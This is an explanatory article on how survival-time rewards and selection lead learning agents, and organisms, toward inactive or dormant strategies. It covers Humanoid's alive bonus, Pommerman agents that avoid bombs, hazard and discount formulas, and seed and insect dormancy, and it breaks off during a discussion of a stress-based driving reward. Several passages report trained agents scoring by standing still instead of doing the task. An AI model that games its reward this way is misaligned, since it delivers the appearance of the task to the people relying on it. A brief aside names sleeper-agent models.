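# Why selection for survival time breeds dormant and inactive strategies in learning agents

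## Survival objectives, inactivity and dormancy

A survival objective is any reward or selection rule that favours agents that last longer. Engineers use survival objectives to train simulated robots, and biologists study how natural selection shapes organisms' lifespans and resting stages. In both fields, an agent or organism sometimes lasts longest by doing very little.

Humanoid is a standard test problem in which a program learns to make a simulated two-legged body walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Gymnasium, a free library of such problems, gives the default scoring on its *Humanoid* documentation page. The program earns 5 points for every simulation step at which the body's torso is between 1 and 2 metres off the ground. It earns another 1.25 points per step for each metre per second of forward speed, and loses a little for large joint forces and hard contacts.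 The run stops if the torso leaves that height range, and otherwise after 1,000 steps, or 15 simulated seconds.

The simulator rewards the robot for every step it stays upright, so the robot can score well without walking. Standing still for the whole run scores about 5,000 points. Walking at one metre per second scores 6.25 points per step, so a walker has to stay up for 800 steps to match that. A good walker that lasts the whole run scores about 6,250, but a beginner that falls after 50 steps scores little more than 300. Some trained agents end up just standing still.

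### Reward, termination and hazard

In Humanoid, the agent is the program that sets the forces at the body's 17 motorised joints. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations, such as joint positions and speeds, into an action, which is a set of 17 forces. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An alive bonus is a fixed part of the reward given for every step before the run ends, such as Humanoid's 5 points.

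An episode is one run from the starting pose to the end. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* guide calls an episode "terminated" if the robot crashed or finished its task, and "truncated" if the software stopped it at a time limit. In Humanoid, an episode terminates when the robot falls over and is truncated at 1,000 steps, so a robot still standing at that point has not failed.

The hazard is the probability of termination at a given step, given survival up to that step. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022), which proposes a method for choosing treatments in intensive care, uses the same quantity with death as the terminating event, and makes it depend on both the patient's condition and the treatment. An agent can learn to survive longer because its actions affect the hazard. If the hazard stays at 1% per step, the chance of lasting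 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the average run lasts 100 steps. Halving the hazard doubles the length of the average run.

Most learning algorithms also apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) explains that this factor can be read as the probability that the episode continues for another step. A factor of 0.99 is therefore equivalent to a 1% hazard per step that no action can reduce. Under that factor, an alive bonus of 5 points per step is worth 500 points in total even if the run never ends, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its face value. An agent with a survival objective and a low discount factor has little reason to prepare for distant dangers.

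Designers can reward survival in several ways that are not quite equivalent. With an alive bonus, the total reward grows with the length of the run. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the usual reward is one point per step, but Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page also describes a setting that gives nothing per step and −1 at termination. Without discounting, that setting gives the same score to a fall at step 10 and a fall at step 490. The later fall scores higher only with a discount factor below 1, which shrinks later penalties.

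Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, states the objective as a probability. An "alive flag" equals 1 for as long as the agent lives, and the best policy is the one most likely to keep the flag at 1 through a whole stretch of time. That probability is built from the chances of getting through each step, multiplied together, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Yoshida shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can work towards it if the reward at each step is the logarithm of the chance of surviving that step. (Strictly, the algorithm then maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the target.)

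Two survival objectives, average lifetime and the probability of surviving to a deadline, can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy always falls at step 900, while another falls immediately half the time and otherwise reaches the cap of 1,000 steps. The first policy lasts 900 steps on average, compared with about 500 for the second, but it never reaches the cap.

### Learning, evolutionary search and filtering

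Survival time can matter because agents are rewarded for it during learning, because an evolutionary search selects variants that survive longer, or simply because agents that don't last drop out of the population.

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training described so far, a single agent keeps revising its policy. The effect of an alive bonus depends on its size relative to the other rewards. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared simulated walkers trained with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, scoring every finished policy without the bonus to keep the comparison fair. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did clearly best. When the bonus was too large, the algorithm collected the survival reward and neglected the others. But it had trouble discovering even a basic gait with no bonus, so designers can't simply remove it.

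A task reward may also contain an unlabelled survival objective. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two otherwise identical agents learned to control the same simulated body. One improved its policy using the task reward and the other using survival alone. Their survival scores were 0.691 and 0.683, a difference well within the spread of the results. The task reward was one minus a cost, and the constant "one" already put strong pressure on the agent to survive. The comparison covered only one body and one training procedure, but whenever every step gives a positive reward, extending a run increases the total.

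Evolutionary search scores a population of policies, drops the worst and makes altered copies of the best. Stanley and Miikkulainen, who introduced the NEAT method for evolving neural networks in 2002, used survival time as the score in one experiment, counting the steps for which each network kept two poles balanced on a cart. With a population of 150 networks, the search took 24 generations on average to find one that lasted 100,000 steps, about half an hour of simulated time.

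A harder version of the task withheld all information about speed. A network could have succeeded there by jerking the cart back and forth so quickly that the poles only wiggled in the air. To prevent this, Stanley and Miikkulainen used a fitness function, devised earlier by Gruau and colleagues, that penalised oscillation. The easy way to survive in this task was to move rapidly, so survival objectives do not always favour stillness.

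Filtering needs neither a reward nor copying. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) describes how it could have worked in chemistry before life began, with stable arrangements of molecules becoming common because the less stable ones vanished sooner. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) repeats an older example from geology, in which granite weathers, its feldspar and mica dissolve, and the quartz remains as a beach, although no grain of quartz has become tougher.

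Filtering a fixed stock can only pick out what was already there. Learning and evolutionary search keep producing new variants and build on those that did well. Arthur calls this process cumulative selection and includes the ordinary training of neural networks in it. Someone guessing all the letters of a particular 23-letter phrase afresh once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to get it right, but only about ten minutes if each correct letter stayed in place once found. The evolutionary biology website Frozen Evolution applies the contrast to lifespan. Under sorting alone, newly formed individuals have the same life expectancy as before, whereas under selection with inheritance the average keeps rising.

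How to interpret a collection of inert survivors depends on the process that produced it. If that process merely filtered existing candidates, the survivors show only that inert candidates outlasted the others present. An active strategy that would have lasted longer may never have been among the candidates. Learning and evolutionary search can in principle construct such a strategy, although they may also stop at a simpler one.

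### What counts as inactivity

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) formalise the obvious definition of inactivity as a policy that always takes a "do nothing" action. They observe that this is safe in many cases, such as for a cleaning robot, but that a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing.

CartPole shows a deeper problem with the definition. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the agent can only push left or push right, so it cannot do nothing. The episode ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre, and it is capped at 500 steps. Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum* is a version of the same problem in which the agent can adjust the force, including setting it to zero. But an upright pole is unstable, so any slight initial tilt grows. Without a push to correct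 it, the pole soon passes the limit of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, and the episode ends. To last, the agent has to keep correcting the tilt.

An inactive policy is therefore one that keeps to the option with the least engagement with the world, however much effort that option takes. In Humanoid, standing takes constant small corrections, and a body with all its joint forces at zero would collapse. Yet a robot that stands on one spot for 1,000 steps is inactive, because it goes nowhere, handles nothing and leaves its surroundings as they were. Motor output is thus the wrong measure of inactivity. *The relationship between fasting-induced torpor, sleep, and wakefulness in laboratory mice* similarly characterises wakefulness by movement together with "active engagement with the environment", which an animal needs for feeding, mating and defence.

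This definition ranks the policies available to an agent in a particular environment, so standing counts as inactive in Humanoid because the agent could have walked. In CartPole, the agent has nothing to engage with except the pole, and the policy that survives is also the policy that does the task. An experiment on CartPole can therefore show whether an agent learns to survive, but not whether a survival objective draws it away from something more useful.

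Engagement is harder to measure than to define. One possible measure comes from *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test suite for unwanted side effects, which compares the states that follow an agent's actions with the states that would have followed had it done nothing. The smaller the difference, the less the agent has engaged with its world. The comparison needs a "do nothing" action, which CartPole lacks. It also works badly where small disturbances spread, because almost any movement in such an environment leads to a very different state, as Lindner and colleagues note. A slight movement could then score as high as a major change to the surroundings.

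### Dormancy, caution, waiting and hiding

Several other behaviours, including dormancy, resemble inactivity for a while. *Principles of seed banks* (Lennon, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) defines dormancy as "a reversible state of reduced metabolic activity". A Humanoid that stands until the cap is inactive but not dormant, because it has not switched to a low-energy state and nothing in its policy would set it moving again.

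Caution means acting in ways that keep the hazard low, and it can require quick action, as when a careful driver brakes or steers away from danger. *SafeLife 1.0* warns against confusing caution with inactivity, because one common method of penalising side effects may predispose agents "to inaction precisely when safety demands that they act". Waiting for an opportunity differs from both because the policy includes a condition for moving. A heron, for example, stands at the water's edge until a fish comes within reach. Hiding lowers exposure to a particular threat and often begins with a burst of activity, such as a dash for the burrow.

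A short observation can't tell these apart. A robot that has stood still for 200 steps may be going to stand there until the cap, or it may be waiting for a door to open. The difference lies in what the policy would do if circumstances changed, so the way to find out is to open the door. (The terms "dormant neurons", for units in a neural network that have almost stopped responding, and "sleeper agents", for AI models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger releases, belong to different subjects.)

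The best-known examples of dormancy come from seeds and insects. Some of an annual plant's seeds stay dormant in the soil even when conditions are ideal for sprouting, and theorists have modelled this for more than half a century. Darwin once saw more than 500 plants come up from three tablespoons of pond mud, and Lennon and colleagues report that 90% or more of the bacteria and fungi in soil can be dormant. Diapause is a programmed arrest of development with lowered metabolism. According to *Unraveling the Big Sleep*, it occurs mainly in insects and in a few mammals. A dormant animal lives on stored fuel, as *Aestivation in Nature* explains, and resumes growth and reproduction when conditions improve. Dormant animals can still move. Adult monarch butterflies, for example, migrate long distances during diapause while their reproduction is on hold.

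## When doing nothing maximises survival time

Rewarding an agent for lasting longer does not by itself make inactivity its best policy. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's harder pole-balancing task, the easy way to last was to jerk the cart back and forth. But an inactive policy is certain to be at least as good as any other if the objective and the environment together satisfy four premises:

1. Only the time before termination counts, and more of it is always better.
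2. An inactive option is available at every step.
3. The hazard of the inactive option is never higher than that of any alternative.
4. Taking the inactive option never leaves the agent with worse prospects than an alternative would have.

An agent's prospects are its chances of surviving any given number of further steps if it stays inactive throughout. The premise about prospects compares agents that have survived the present step, because the premise about hazard already covers the risk of that step.

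Suppose a robot can spend each step either in a shelter, where the hazard is 1%, or outside, where it is 3%, and nothing else about its situation changes. If only survival counts, all four premises hold. The robot lasts 100 steps on average if it always stays in the shelter, and about 33 if it always stays outside.

### Why the premises are enough

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left in a period. With one step left, only that step's hazard matters, and no option has a lower hazard than inactivity. Now suppose that inactivity is the best policy whenever n steps remain, and consider an agent with n + 1 steps left. Its chance of surviving them all is its chance of surviving the next step, multiplied by its average chance of surviving n more steps from wherever that step leads. Inactivity maximises the first factor because no option has a lower hazard, and the second because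 it never worsens the agent's prospects. It is therefore also the best policy with n + 1 steps left, and so for any number of steps.

*On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels* (2013) uses the same kind of induction to prove that always picking the communication channel that looks best now is optimal when channels vary in quality. That proof also needs four assumptions. Without such assumptions, the best choice for the next step can be a bad choice for the whole run.

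The same inactive policy gives the best chance of surviving any number of steps, whether 10, 100 or 1,000. The average lifetime is the sum of the chances of reaching each step, so inactivity maximises that too. It also maximises a discounted alive bonus, which adds up the same chances with shrinking weights. For runs without a time limit, *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (Ross, 1972) gives a shortcut for proving that a policy is optimal. If rewards are never negative, it is enough to check that no agent could gain by departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it.

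### What happens without each premise

The conclusion can fail if the robot is also rewarded for something besides survival. If it earns one point for every step it survives and three more for each step outside, staying in the shelter is worth 100 points on average. Going out is worth four points a step for about 33 steps, or about 133 points. The robot now scores higher outside, although it survives only a third as long there.

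Without the shelter, the robot can only travel along a footpath with a hazard of 3% or a road with a hazard of 5%. The policy that survives longest keeps to the footpath, and the robot never stops moving. CartPole is similar, because its agent can only choose between two pushes.

Staying inactive in a shelter may be the more dangerous option if the roof is about to fall in. If the hazard inside is 4% per step, the robot lasts 25 steps on average by staying in and 33 by going out. Doing nothing is also dangerous for a driver on a highway.

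The premise about prospects is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail even when inactivity is the safest choice at every step. Suppose the robot's battery goes flat after 19 steps in the shelter, a flat battery ends the run at the next step wherever the robot is, and one step outside in the sun recharges it fully. A robot that never leaves the shelter lasts about 18 steps on average, less than one that lives outside. The robot lasts longest, about 91 steps on average, if it goes out for one step only when the battery is almost empty. An agent may also have reason to act if taking a risk now, such as climbing up to mend the roof, lowers the hazard later.

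The premises are sufficient for inactivity to be the best strategy, but not necessary. If the robot earns one extra point for each step outside, survival is no longer the only thing rewarded, but going out is worth only 67 points and staying in still scores higher. A formula below gives the reward a task must offer for going out to score higher.

### Ties

The proof still holds if the inactive option is only as safe as the alternatives. If acting and waiting carry the same hazard and lead to equally good prospects, inactivity is one of several best policies, and a survival objective favours neither acting nor waiting.

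*Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moazami and Doerschuk, 2020) describes a tie between acting and doing nothing in the video game Pong, where the agent moves a paddle to stop a ball from getting past. After hitting the ball back, the agent can't lose points until the ball returns, whatever it does. Moving the paddle during that time is as safe as keeping it still.

When active and inactive strategies survive equally long, something else determines which one an agent learns, and it may be a small term elsewhere in the reward. For example, a Humanoid that never falls collects the same alive bonus whether it walks or stands, but the reward for forward speed favours walking and the penalty for large joint forces favours standing. Without such terms, the outcome may depend on the agent's initial policy or on chance events in training. In a population that only loses members,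 active and inactive agents with equal hazards stay in roughly the same proportions.

Inactive survivors are evidence of selection for inactivity only if activity was more dangerous. If nothing threatened the agents, active ones would have survived too.

### How long an agent lasts

With a constant hazard h, an agent goes through one step and then, with probability 1 − h, is back in the situation it started from. Its average lifetime L therefore satisfies

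L = 1 + (1 − h)L,

which gives L = 1/h. (The count includes the step at which the agent fails.) The same reasoning works when the situation changes from step to step. *Optimal entanglement distribution policies in homogeneous repeater chains with cutoffs* (2022), a paper about quantum networks, proves the general version: the average time to the end is one step plus the average time remaining from whatever state comes next.

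An episode cap of T steps shortens the sum. The agent is certain to begin its first step, begins the second with probability 1 − h, the third with probability (1 − h)^2, and so on until T terms have gone in. The total is

(1 − (1 − h)^T)/h,

or simply T if the hazard is zero. With a cap of 1,000 steps, an agent with no hazard lasts 1,000 steps, an agent with a hazard of 0.001 lasts 632 on average, and an agent with a hazard of 0.01 lasts about 100.

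The cap makes almost no difference to the agent with a hazard of 0.01, which nearly always fails long before step 1,000. But it removes much of the reward for being extremely safe. Without a cap, lowering the hazard from 0.001 to zero would raise the average lifetime from 1,000 steps to infinity. With the cap, it raises the average only from 632 steps to 1,000. Under a cap of 100 steps, the averages would be 95 and 100, so a perfectly safe inactive policy would have little advantage over a slightly risky active one.

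These formulas hold only when the hazard is constant. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out that only a constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that the agent's chance of lasting another ten steps is the same however long it has already lasted. For a robot with a draining battery, that chance falls as the charge runs down.

Uncertainty about the hazard also matters. Suppose the robot's shelter has a known hazard of 1% per step, while the hazard outside is either 0.1% or 1.9% for the whole run, with equal probability, and the robot cannot tell which. The average hazard outside is also 1%, but the robot survives for an average of 526 steps there, compared with 100 in the shelter, because it lasts 1,000 steps on average in the safer world and 53 in the more dangerous one. Robots in the dangerous world tend to fail early, so the longer a robot has survived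 outside, the more likely it is to be in the safer world. Its expected hazard, given that it is still alive, is 1% at the first step and lower after that. The premise about hazard must therefore hold throughout the run, not only at the start.

Fedus and colleagues give a general version of this effect, taken from Sozou (1998). If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with average k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). With an average hazard of 1% per step, the chance of lasting 1,000 steps is about 9%, compared with less than 1 in 20,000 when the hazard is known to be 1%. An unfamiliar activity can therefore offer a better chance of long survival than a familiar resting place that is equally dangerous on average.

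### How much a task has to pay

Most survival rewards are combined with other rewards. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method that uses human motion to train humanoids to move, adds a constant survival reward at every step to the rewards for following commands. The stated purposes of this survival reward are to encourage longer episodes and to keep the total reward positive.

Suppose an agent receives an alive bonus b at every step and an extra task reward r at every step on which it is active. Its discount factor is g. The hazard is h₀ when it is inactive and a higher h₁ when it is active. Nothing else changes from step to step.

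The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) proves that a discounted problem of this kind always has an optimal policy, and that the agent can find one by choosing the best action in each state, given the value of the states that follow. This problem has only one state, so the same action is best every time, and we only need to compare constant inactivity with constant activity.

The value of constant inactivity, V₀, is the present bonus plus the discounted value of carrying on if the agent survives:

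V₀ = b + g(1 − h₀)V₀, so V₀ = b/(1 − g(1 − h₀)).

Constant activity pays b + r at each step, but with the higher hazard:

V₁ = (b + r)/(1 − g(1 − h₁)).

Inactivity wins when V₀ is larger than V₁. Rearranging that condition gives

r/b < g(h₁ − h₀)/(1 − g(1 − h₀)).

The right-hand side is the threshold task reward, as a multiple of the alive bonus, at which the agent is indifferent between acting and doing nothing.

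If inactivity is perfectly safe and activity has a hazard of 2%, the threshold for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is 1.98, so the task reward must be almost twice the alive bonus, b, before acting is worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is only 0.18. The threshold rises with the discount factor because the agent places more value on the future bonuses it would lose in a fall. At a discount factor of 0.99, those bonuses are worth 99b, so a 2% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 1.98b. At 0.9, they are worth only 9b, and the expected loss is 0.18b.

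The threshold falls quickly if the inactive option is itself a little dangerous. The following values all assume an active hazard of 2%.

| Hazard when inactive | g = 0.9 | g = 0.99 | g = 0.999 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.98 | 19.98 | No limit |
| 0.5% | 0.13 | 0.99 | 2.50 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |

Without discounting or a cap, the threshold is h₁/h₀ − 1, so only the ratio of the hazards matters. In the robot's case, that ratio is three and the threshold is two, which is why three extra points per step brought the robot out of its shelter and one extra point did not. If the inactive option is perfectly safe, however, no finite task reward is enough, because an agent that stays inactive collects bonuses for ever. Every real training run has a discount factor below 1 or a time limit, so this case doesn't arise, but a patient agent with a very safe resting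 place comes close to it.

The formula also gives a limit on how often a walking Humanoid can fall before standing still becomes the better strategy. Under the default scoring, walking at one metre per second adds a quarter of the alive bonus, so r/b is 0.25. We assume that a standing Humanoid never falls, and we ignore the small penalties for force and contact. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit at that speed is about one fall in 400 steps. At three metres per second, r/b is 0.75 and the limit is about one fall in 130 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about one fall in 36 steps even at one metre per second.

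The active hazard also depends on the agent's skill. A beginner that falls every 50 steps has a hazard of 2%, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it scores better by standing still. With a better policy, the same body might walk for thousands of steps without falling, and would then score better by walking. So the best policy overall can be active even when inactivity beats every active policy the agent has learned so far.

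Increasing the alive bonus lowers r/b and favours inactivity, which fits the results with large bonuses in *Learning to Locomote*. But the threshold formula only shows which of two finished policies scores higher, not whether training will find that policy.

### Lasting long and reaching a date

A designer may care less about average lifetime than about whether an agent is still running at a particular time. This is a standard definition of safety in control engineering. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) defines safety as the probability that a system stays within a set of safe states for a chosen number of steps, and proves that a policy can maximise this probability without randomness or a memory of the past.

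When the four premises hold, inactivity gives the best chance of surviving to any given date and therefore the longest average lifetime, so it is the best strategy under both objectives. Without the premises, the objectives can conflict.

Ross gives an example from gambling. A gambler may bet any whole number of dollars up to what she has, and either wins or loses that amount. She wants to keep playing for as long as possible. Betting one dollar at a time, which Ross calls timid play, is the least engagement the game allows. If she has at least an even chance on each bet, timid play gives her the best chance of lasting any given number of games.

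Suppose that she wins only 10% of her bets and has two dollars left. A one-dollar bet loses 80 cents on average, so timid play lasts an average of 2.5 games. If she bets both dollars first and plays timidly after that, she lasts an average of only 1.5 games. Yet the bold opening gives her a 10% chance of playing at least five games, compared with 4.4% for timid play, because winning the first bet leaves her with four dollars, enough for four more games even if she loses them all. The premise about prospects fails here because the bold bet usually ruins her but leaves her much better off if she wins. *Maximising Survival, Growth, and Goal Reaching Under Borrowing Constraints* (2012) describes a similar conflict in unfavourable games, where timid play maximises the expected playing time but bold play maximises the probability of success.

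The two objectives also differ on whether the timing of an unavoidable risk matters. Suppose an agent must make one crossing that has a 50% chance of killing it at some point before step 1,000, and is otherwise safe. Its chance of reaching step 1,000 is 50% whenever it crosses. But its average lifetime is about 500 steps if it crosses at the start and 950 if it waits until step 900. An agent that maximises average lifetime will therefore delay the crossing for as long as it can, and for most of the run it will look like an agent that never crosses.

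The mathematics of reaching a date is simplest if the hazard at each step depends only on the policy and the step number. The logarithm that Yoshida uses then turns the chance of surviving all N steps into an exact sum:

log P(survive N steps) = log(1 − h) at step 1 + log(1 − h) at step 2 + … + log(1 − h) at step N.

Each term log(1 − h) is zero or negative. When the hazards are small, each term is close to −h, so maximising the sum is nearly the same as minimising the total hazard. Larger hazards reduce the sum disproportionately, so a single step with a hazard of 50% reduces it by as much as 69 steps with a hazard of 1%. If inactivity has the lowest hazard at every step and does not raise later hazards, it gives the highest sum.

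Randomness usually affects which states an agent passes through, and then the sum of logarithms is no longer exact. *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) explains that the probability of surviving a step depends on having survived the earlier ones, so its logarithm is not generally a reward determined by the agent's current state. Yoshida's reward uses the probability of survival in each state the agent actually visits, so it maximises only a lower bound.

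The gap between the bound and the true objective can change which policy scores best. Suppose one route gives a fixed 65% chance of surviving to the date. A second route leads with equal probability to a place where survival is certain or to one where it is 36% likely. The second route is better, with a 68% chance overall. But averaging the logarithms gives it the same score as a fixed 60% chance, so an agent trained on that average would take the first route. Because the logarithm heavily penalises very poor chances, it can make an agent more cautious than its true objective requires.

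Hoshino and Nakahira offer an exact alternative. They add the time remaining to the agent's state and give a single reward of 1 if the agent is still safe when the time runs out. The expected reward then equals the probability of staying safe. However, the agent receives no reward before the deadline, so ordinary learning gets little feedback. To compensate, Hoshino and Nakahira add equations describing how the physical system behaves, which spread information about danger from one state to its neighbours.

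The ordinary discounted alive bonus lies between the two objectives. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that it is proportional to the chance of being alive at a randomly drawn time, with nearer times more likely than distant ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, that time is on average 99 steps away. A high score does not guarantee survival to any particular time. An agent that sits safely until its supplies run out at step 500 and then always dies gets 99.3% of the maximum score but has no chance of reaching step 1,000.

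## Inactive policies found in trained agents

An agent that stands still at the end of training may have found the best policy for its reward, in which case the fault is in the reward. Learning may instead have failed by stopping at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a very different policy would score higher.

A single active policy that scores higher under the same reward proves that inactivity was not the global optimum. Proving that it was a local optimum is harder, because it requires checking that small changes to the inactive policy lower its score. Researchers have seldom done this, and a run that looks stuck may only have ended too soon. Most published cases date from 2013 to 2023, so they are evidence about the learning algorithms of those years.

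### Robots that stand still

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained simulated walkers in which each joint force is a weighted sum of the walker's observations. All the weights start at zero. In each round, the training method tries many small random changes to the weights. It runs the simulator once with each change and once with its opposite, and moves the weights towards whichever scored higher.

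Under the default rewards, the search found policies that kept the robot standing still for 1,000 steps, which in Humanoid earns almost 5,000 points. Mania and colleagues then subtracted the alive bonus during training but still scored the finished policies with the default reward. Their best Humanoid policies averaged over 11,500 points. The bonus can account for at most 5,000 of these, so the robot earned the rest by moving forward. Standing still was therefore not optimal, even with the bonus included.

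The search had trouble moving from standing still to walking because learning to walk involves a lot of falling. A Humanoid that leans forward for the first time usually topples within a few dozen time steps and loses thousands of points in survival bonuses. Without the bonus, standing earns slightly less than zero, and a robot that lurches forward before it falls can earn more than one that stands.

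Mania and colleagues call the standing policies "likely local optima". The qualifier "likely" is reasonable because they don't report how many runs ended that way or how small changes affected a standing policy. They did repeat their training 100 times per task, but without the bonus, and some of those Humanoids still found odd ways to move, such as hopping on one leg, walking backwards or moving in a swirl.

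Mania and colleagues also point out a problem with the thresholds other researchers used for success. One team had counted Humanoid as solved at 2,500 points and another at 5,280, but a robot that never takes a step easily passes the first threshold and comes within about 6% of the second. Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead.

The incentive remains in Humanoid v5, the current version, because Gymnasium has kept the same bonus and time limit. The version history lists one correction to the bonus, which earlier versions gave even on a step when the robot had already fallen. Since a fall normally ends the run at once, the correction removes at most one step's bonus per run.

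*Learning to Locomote* provides a more controlled comparison. It trained a two-legged walker called Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, using ten training runs per setting. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward. With no bonus, it learned to fall forward, because falling briefly moves the body in the right direction. The researchers describe both outcomes as local optima.

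A rough calculation from their other results suggests that standing still was only a local optimum here too, when the bonus was 5. Walkers trained in the default environment, where the bonus is 1, scored about 2,459 points on average. With a bonus of 5, the same walkers would earn four more points for every step they stayed up, while a motionless walker would earn at most 5,000 points in total. The moving walkers would score higher if they stayed up for an average of at least 636 of the 1,000 steps, which they probably did.

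Another experiment in the same study supports that reading. Its walkers normally set the force at each joint, but in one variant they set a target angle, and a built-in controller moved the joint towards it. This makes standing very easy to learn, because one constant set of angles holds the body in a fixed pose and collects the bonus. Agents with these controls got stuck more often, and the problem was worst in Walker2D. The researchers solved it without changing the reward, by starting training from a wide range of poses and returning to the usual pose once the agent had a basic gait. If standing had been the true optimum, agents would have returned to it even with better exploration.

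Removing the bonus worked for Mania and colleagues but failed for Walker2D in the other study. The two studies used different learning algorithms and simulators, so neither result refutes the other. Mania and colleagues suspect that designers added the bonus to help policies that choose their actions partly at random. Such policies jitter constantly, so they are less likely to settle into a motionless pose. The policies that Mania and colleagues trained had no such randomness.

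### Pommerman: surviving without bombs

Pommerman is a last-survivor game based on the console game Bomberman. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board full of walls. At each step an agent moves one square, stays put or lays a bomb, which explodes ten steps later and kills any agent within reach, including the one that laid it. Bombs are also the only way to clear wooden walls and kill opponents. In *Pommerman*, Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) introduced the game as a test for learning agents and warned of a local optimum in which the agent avoids blowing itself up by never laying a bomb.

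An agent of this kind may still move around, but it counts as inactive here because it changes neither the board nor its opponents.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how dangerous bombs are to an untrained agent. They assume that the agent has just laid a bomb, that nothing else on the board moves, and that at each step the agent picks at random among staying put and moving in one of four directions. Over the nine steps before the explosion, it can follow 5⁹ (about two million) equally likely sequences of actions.

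Gao and colleagues count the sequences without listing them. For each square, they count the sequences that end there after one step, then after two, and so on. Each new count is the sum of the previous counts for every square from which some action leads there. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, and one that has stepped off its bomb can't step back on. After nine steps, they add up the counts for all the squares in the flames and divide by the total number of sequences.

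On a typical starting board, the chance of death was 38%, 38%, 39% and 46% for the four corners. In the best case, an empty board with the agent in the middle, it was 16%. In the worst case, a dead-end corridor, only one of the two million sequences is safe.

Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* that an agent with a 40% risk of dying per bomb survives b bombs with probability 0.6^b. Gao and colleagues consider eight bombs a realistic number for clearing a path to an opponent. The chance of surviving all eight is 1.7%, or 25% at the empty board's 16% risk per bomb. The game's own reward comes only at the end, so even an agent that survives all eight has not yet earned it.

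The formula treats the bombs as independent and assumes the agent never improves. An agent that had cut its risk to 5% per bomb would survive eight bombs about two times in three. But the agent has to practise with bombs to get from 40% to 5%, and it loses nearly every game while practising.

Gao and colleagues tested this by training an agent with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, against opponents that never moved. To win, the agent had to kill them within 800 steps. Its success rate stayed at zero through five days of training, which covered 400,000 games in 5,000 iterations of 80. The researchers then added action pruning, a filter that removes, at every step, any action that would leave the agent unable to escape a blast in time. With pruning, the same algorithm learned to win. The finished agent also won about 40% of four-player games against three copies of the game's standard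 hand-written opponent, where an equally strong player would win about 25%.

The motionless opponents make the two kinds of optimum easy to separate. They lay no bombs, so an agent that lays none either cannot die. If only survival counted, never bombing would be a true optimum. But Gao and colleagues scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. Under that scoring, avoiding bombs secures a draw, random bombing almost always loses, and skilled bombing wins. Never bombing is the best a beginner can do, but it is well short of the best possible. (Small extra rewards, such as 0.001 for moving to a square the agent had not visited recently, don't change the order.)

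Gao and colleagues report only that the agents in the failed run never won. The agents may have stopped laying bombs, but they would also never have won if they had kept blowing themselves up. The claim that agents commonly learn to avoid bombs appears in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* and in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019). Both papers cite Resnick and colleagues, who knew the game well but did not publish a count, so the three papers amount to one observation.

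*Action Guidance with MCTS* describes an agent that survived without winning. The agent was a planning program that tried out random continuations before each move, in a two-player game on a smaller board. Against a motionless opponent, it did not often kill itself but failed to kill the opponent, and it tied so many games that it scored worse than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A tie counted as −1 in this version, so the agent gained no points by surviving to the time limit.

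Even this scoring can favour survival during learning. Kartal and colleagues' companion paper used a discount factor of 0.999, so a penalty of −1 counts as −0.99 at step 10 but only −0.45 at step 800. A learner that can't yet win does better by delaying the end of the game, and the easiest way to do that is to leave the bombs alone.

Resnick and colleagues mention other agents that learned to lay bombs and then kick them at their opponents, a tactic that even human novices don't attempt. Avoiding bombs is therefore again a local optimum, which agents can escape with better training.

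### Rewards that favour waiting by accident

A designer can create a survival objective without meaning to. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) built a reward from human stress responses so that a simulated car would learn with fewer crashes. Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When a person is anxious, the body diverts blood away from the fingers, and the pulse wave there gets smaller. A neural network learned to predict the size of the wave from the driver's view. Its output ran from 0 to 1, with low values close to walls and in tight turns.

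The car's total reward was a weighted average:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm.

The task reward was the car's speed in one experiment, its distance from the start in another, and 10 points for reaching a goal in a third. A crash ended the episode with a task reward of −10. McDuff and Kapoor averaged the results of ten training runs for each value of λ.

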